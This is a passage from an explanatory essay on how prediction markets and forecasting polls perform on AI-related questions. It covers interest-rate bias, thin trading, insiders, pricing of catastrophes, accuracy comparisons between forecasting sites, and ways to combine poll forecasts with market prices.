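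Forgone interest also keeps prices for rare incidents too high. Suppose a contract on an AI accident within a year trades at 5 cents, while well-informed people put the risk at 2%. They could correct the price by paying 95 cents to bet against the accident. But a 98% chance of receiving a dollar in a year is worth only 94 cents today, so they would do better to leave their money in the bank.

Market prices have a further bias on questions that can settle early. A bet that an event will happen pays as soon as it does, while a bet against it pays only after the deadline. Dana and colleagues found that events priced at 41% to 50% during the first half of a question's duration happened only about a quarter of the time. The pooled beliefs were too high by a similar amount, so the timing of payments may not fully explain the bias.

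An exchange can solve much of the problem by paying interest on the money behind open contracts. If it pays the full 4%, the nine-year contract is worth 60 cents again, and a small disagreement is enough for two people to trade. But traders compare that interest with the returns they expect elsewhere. If they expect 8% a year from shares, their beliefs must still differ by about 40 points before they will trade. People who expect rapid AI progress may also expect high returns from AI companies, so they have more reason than others to invest there instead.

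Traders can also sell before the question settles. Someone who expects others to become more optimistic about AI within a year can buy now and sell at a profit then. This makes long questions more attractive to traders, but the price then partly reflects guesses about future opinion. Reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting another group's forecast, has the same weakness. Polls on nine-year questions don't tie up anyone's money, but forecasters still have to wait nine years for an accuracy score.

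### Thin trading and insiders

Total trading volume can be large even when many individual markets are thinly traded. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 markets about risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges that use real money. These markets had a total trading volume of $3.8 billion, or about $1.3 million each on average, but the median was $82,000. A market about a specialised AI benchmark may attract even less trading.

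An automated dealer helps because a trader can always buy or sell without finding a partner. In the design that the Good Judgment Project used, the price of a yes contract is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where y and n are the numbers of yes and no contracts that the dealer has sold, and b controls how far each purchase moves the price. The project set b at 250. Buying 100 yes contracts in a new market then raised the price from 50% to about 60%. With a small b, one confident person can move the price a long way. With a large b, a few informed traders may not have enough money to move it as far as they should.

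In a market with contracts that pay one dollar and a liquidity parameter b of 250, someone could push the price from 50% to 90% by risking about $400. Goel and colleagues cite studies in which attempts to manipulate prices had small and brief effects, because other traders could profit by correcting them. That protection is weaker in a market that few people watch.

Staff at AI companies may know a benchmark score or a release date before anyone else. If they trade on it in a prediction market, the price may move closer to the truth before the announcement. But company rules or the law may forbid them to trade, and even an honest trader may reveal a secret through the price.

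Insiders also make other people less willing to trade. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, 20% of orders come from people who know the outcome, and the rest are random. A buy order then raises the estimated chance of the event to 60%, and a sell order lowers it to 40%. To avoid losing money on average, someone who quotes prices must sell at 60 cents and buy at 40. This 20-cent spread discourages outsiders who have useful but uncertain information. In the study by Dana and colleagues, prices were less accurate relative to beliefs when spreads were wider.

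Insiders who can also influence the outcome are a greater problem. OpenAI's own risk grades settled several of the AI Digest's questions. In a market with large stakes, someone who helps choose a grade could bet on it before it was published.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* quotes Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, as saying that the company stopped one internal market project because the most useful questions were so sensitive that anyone who saw the prices would have become an insider under securities rules. A poll can keep its pooled forecast private because members don't need to see it to take part.

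### Catastrophes and traders who could cause harm

A contract that pays if AI causes human extinction is worthless to its owner, because nobody would be alive to collect. Even traders who put the chance at 10% have no reason to pay anything for it. The same problem affects less extreme events if they change what money is worth. Suppose a trader gives an event probability p, and a dollar after the event is worth v times as much to that trader as a dollar otherwise. Ignoring interest, the highest price the trader will pay is

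pv / (pv + 1 − p).

A prediction market can misprice an event that would change how much money is worth to traders. Suppose a trader gives an AI incident a 10% chance. If money would lose nine tenths of its value to the trader when the incident happened, the trader would pay at most 1.1 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. If money would become twice as valuable, perhaps because the trader would lose a job, the trader would pay up to 18 cents. A milestone can be mispriced for the same reason. Someone who gives transformative AI a 60% chance, but expects money to be worth half as much if it arrives, will pay no more than 43 cents.

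Polls avoid this distortion because people can state a 10% risk without buying anything. But a promised reward for accuracy would also be worthless after extinction, so polls depend on people answering honestly without one. Questions about smaller harms or warning signs work better for both methods.

A market on incidents can also reward people for causing them. Suppose a contract on an AI-enabled attack trades at 2 cents, and an attacker can buy 50,000 contracts near that price. The attacker spends about $1,000 and receives $50,000 if the attack succeeds. With an automated dealer, the attacker can profit by at most b × ln(1/0.02), or about $980 if b is 250. Raising b to 25,000 makes the price much harder to manipulate but also raises the maximum profit to about $98,000.

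An exchange can limit the size of bets or refuse contracts on harms that one person could cause. Both measures reduce the temptation to cause harm in order to win a bet, though bet limits also keep out informed traders. Polls with modest prizes give attackers much less to gain, so they are safer for questions about deliberate attacks.

### The faults of polls

Poll members often earn little or nothing for accuracy. Goel and colleagues tested an extreme case by paying people three cents per football forecast, whether or not it was accurate, and averaging the answers of those who said they were confident. The average distinguished likely from unlikely winners about as well as the betting market did, with discrimination scores of 0.18 and 0.17. But its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the market. An organiser with enough settled questions could correct much of that error. People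 paid three cents would probably give much worse answers to questions that demand hours of research, such as the effect of AI on biological weapons.

Old answers can also make a pooled forecast less accurate. In the study by Dana and colleagues, dropping the oldest 80% of beliefs accounted for almost half of the final pool's improvement over the plain mean. Market prices also go stale when nobody trades, but traders can profit by correcting a wrong price.

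Poll members can also copy a market price. On ForecastBench's market questions, Dominus found that 442 of the AI and human forecasters scored worse than the price they had seen. None reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters tested. An organiser should therefore ask people for their forecasts before showing them any price.

Both methods depend on who takes part. In an open market, an outsider who thinks the crowd is too optimistic can bet against it, and traders who are repeatedly wrong lose influence. In a plain average, a biased majority keeps its weight until the organiser changes the formula. But the organiser of a poll can invite people who might stay out of a market because they dislike gambling, lack spare money or work for AI companies.

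### Comparing sites on the same questions

Comparing the average Brier scores of forecasting sites is misleading, because some sites have harder questions than others. A fair comparison uses questions with the same settlement rule and forecasts from the same days. Otherwise a site that opens its question after an important announcement has an advantage. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* applied this method to 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions.

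The result is statistically significant, but the test treated the questions as independent even though many were about the war in Ukraine. The bot's operator also chose the questions by personal preference, and the analyst worked for Metaculus. Many more people forecast these questions on Metaculus than on Manifold, where some markets had little trading and out-of-date prices. The comparison is therefore better evidence about a busy poll and a quiet play-money market than about polls and markets in general.

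*Calibration City*, by the developer wasabipesto, reports on a larger project that linked 931 markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Kalshi was ahead overall by only a few percent. Metaculus did best on scientific subjects, while Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport. Ryan Kidd, one of the project's donors, doubted that results from short-term questions that had already closed would apply to the long-range AI questions he cared about, and wasabipesto agreed that they might not.

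Other comparisons are smaller or concern other subjects. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a project that had matched 43 questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold but was still correcting errors in the data. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares Polymarket with superforecasters on 25 central bank meetings. The superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts. He also reports results for 1,756 daily forecasts, but these all concern the same 25 decisions.

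Real money may matter less to a prediction market's accuracy than who trades and how many take part. Hypermind's *Accuracy Report* (2026) finds that its play-money market is about as accurate and well calibrated as Polymarket and Kalshi, though Hypermind was assessing its own product.

None of these results is enough to rank the sites on AI questions. Dana and colleagues found a gap between beliefs and prices that was small compared with the variation between questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the same relative size between the sites, an analyst would need about 400 unrelated questions. With 43 questions, the analyst could reliably detect only a gap about three times as large.

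AI questions are also related. If the gap between two sites' scores on one question has a correlation of 0.1 with the gap on any other, 43 questions provide about as much information as eight unrelated ones, and 931 provide less than ten would.

Suppose one site gives 60% to each of 43 benchmark milestones due by the end of 2026 and another gives 40%. If one strong model reaches all of them, the first site gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the second 0.36, where lower is better. If progress stalls and none is reached, the scores are reversed. Either way, the large gap reflects only which site was more optimistic and whether optimism was right that year.

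### Combining a poll with a price

An organiser who has both a pooled forecast and a market price can average them rather than work out which is better. In the study by Dana and colleagues, the best weights seemed to depend on the time left. In the first half of the time a question was open, the pooled beliefs alone scored 0.232 and the equal average scored 0.240 (lower is better), so the price should have had less than half the weight. In the second half, the equal average scored 0.181, slightly better than either the beliefs or the price alone.

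The organiser doesn't have to run the poll for the whole period. Dana and colleagues calculated the score they would have got by collecting beliefs only during the first 30 days of each question and using the price alone after that. It was 0.218, compared with 0.227 for prices alone and 0.210 for the full combination, so polling on less than a third of the days would have provided about half of the benefit.

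Before averaging a poll with the market price on an AI question that resolves years away, the organiser should check how interest affects the price. If everybody believes a milestone is 60% likely but the nine-year contract trades at 42 cents, averaging the poll with the price gives 51%. Dividing the price by 0.70, the present value of a dollar paid in nine years, restores 60% in this simple case. But a trader who believes the milestone is 60% likely has no reason to buy or sell at any price from 42 to 72 cents, so no single correction is reliable. If the contract pays no interest and hardly anyone trades it, the poll should get nearly all the weight.

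Averaging a pooled forecast with a market price also helps less when each already reflects the other. Poll members may look at market prices, and traders can write programs that trade on a site's public forecast.
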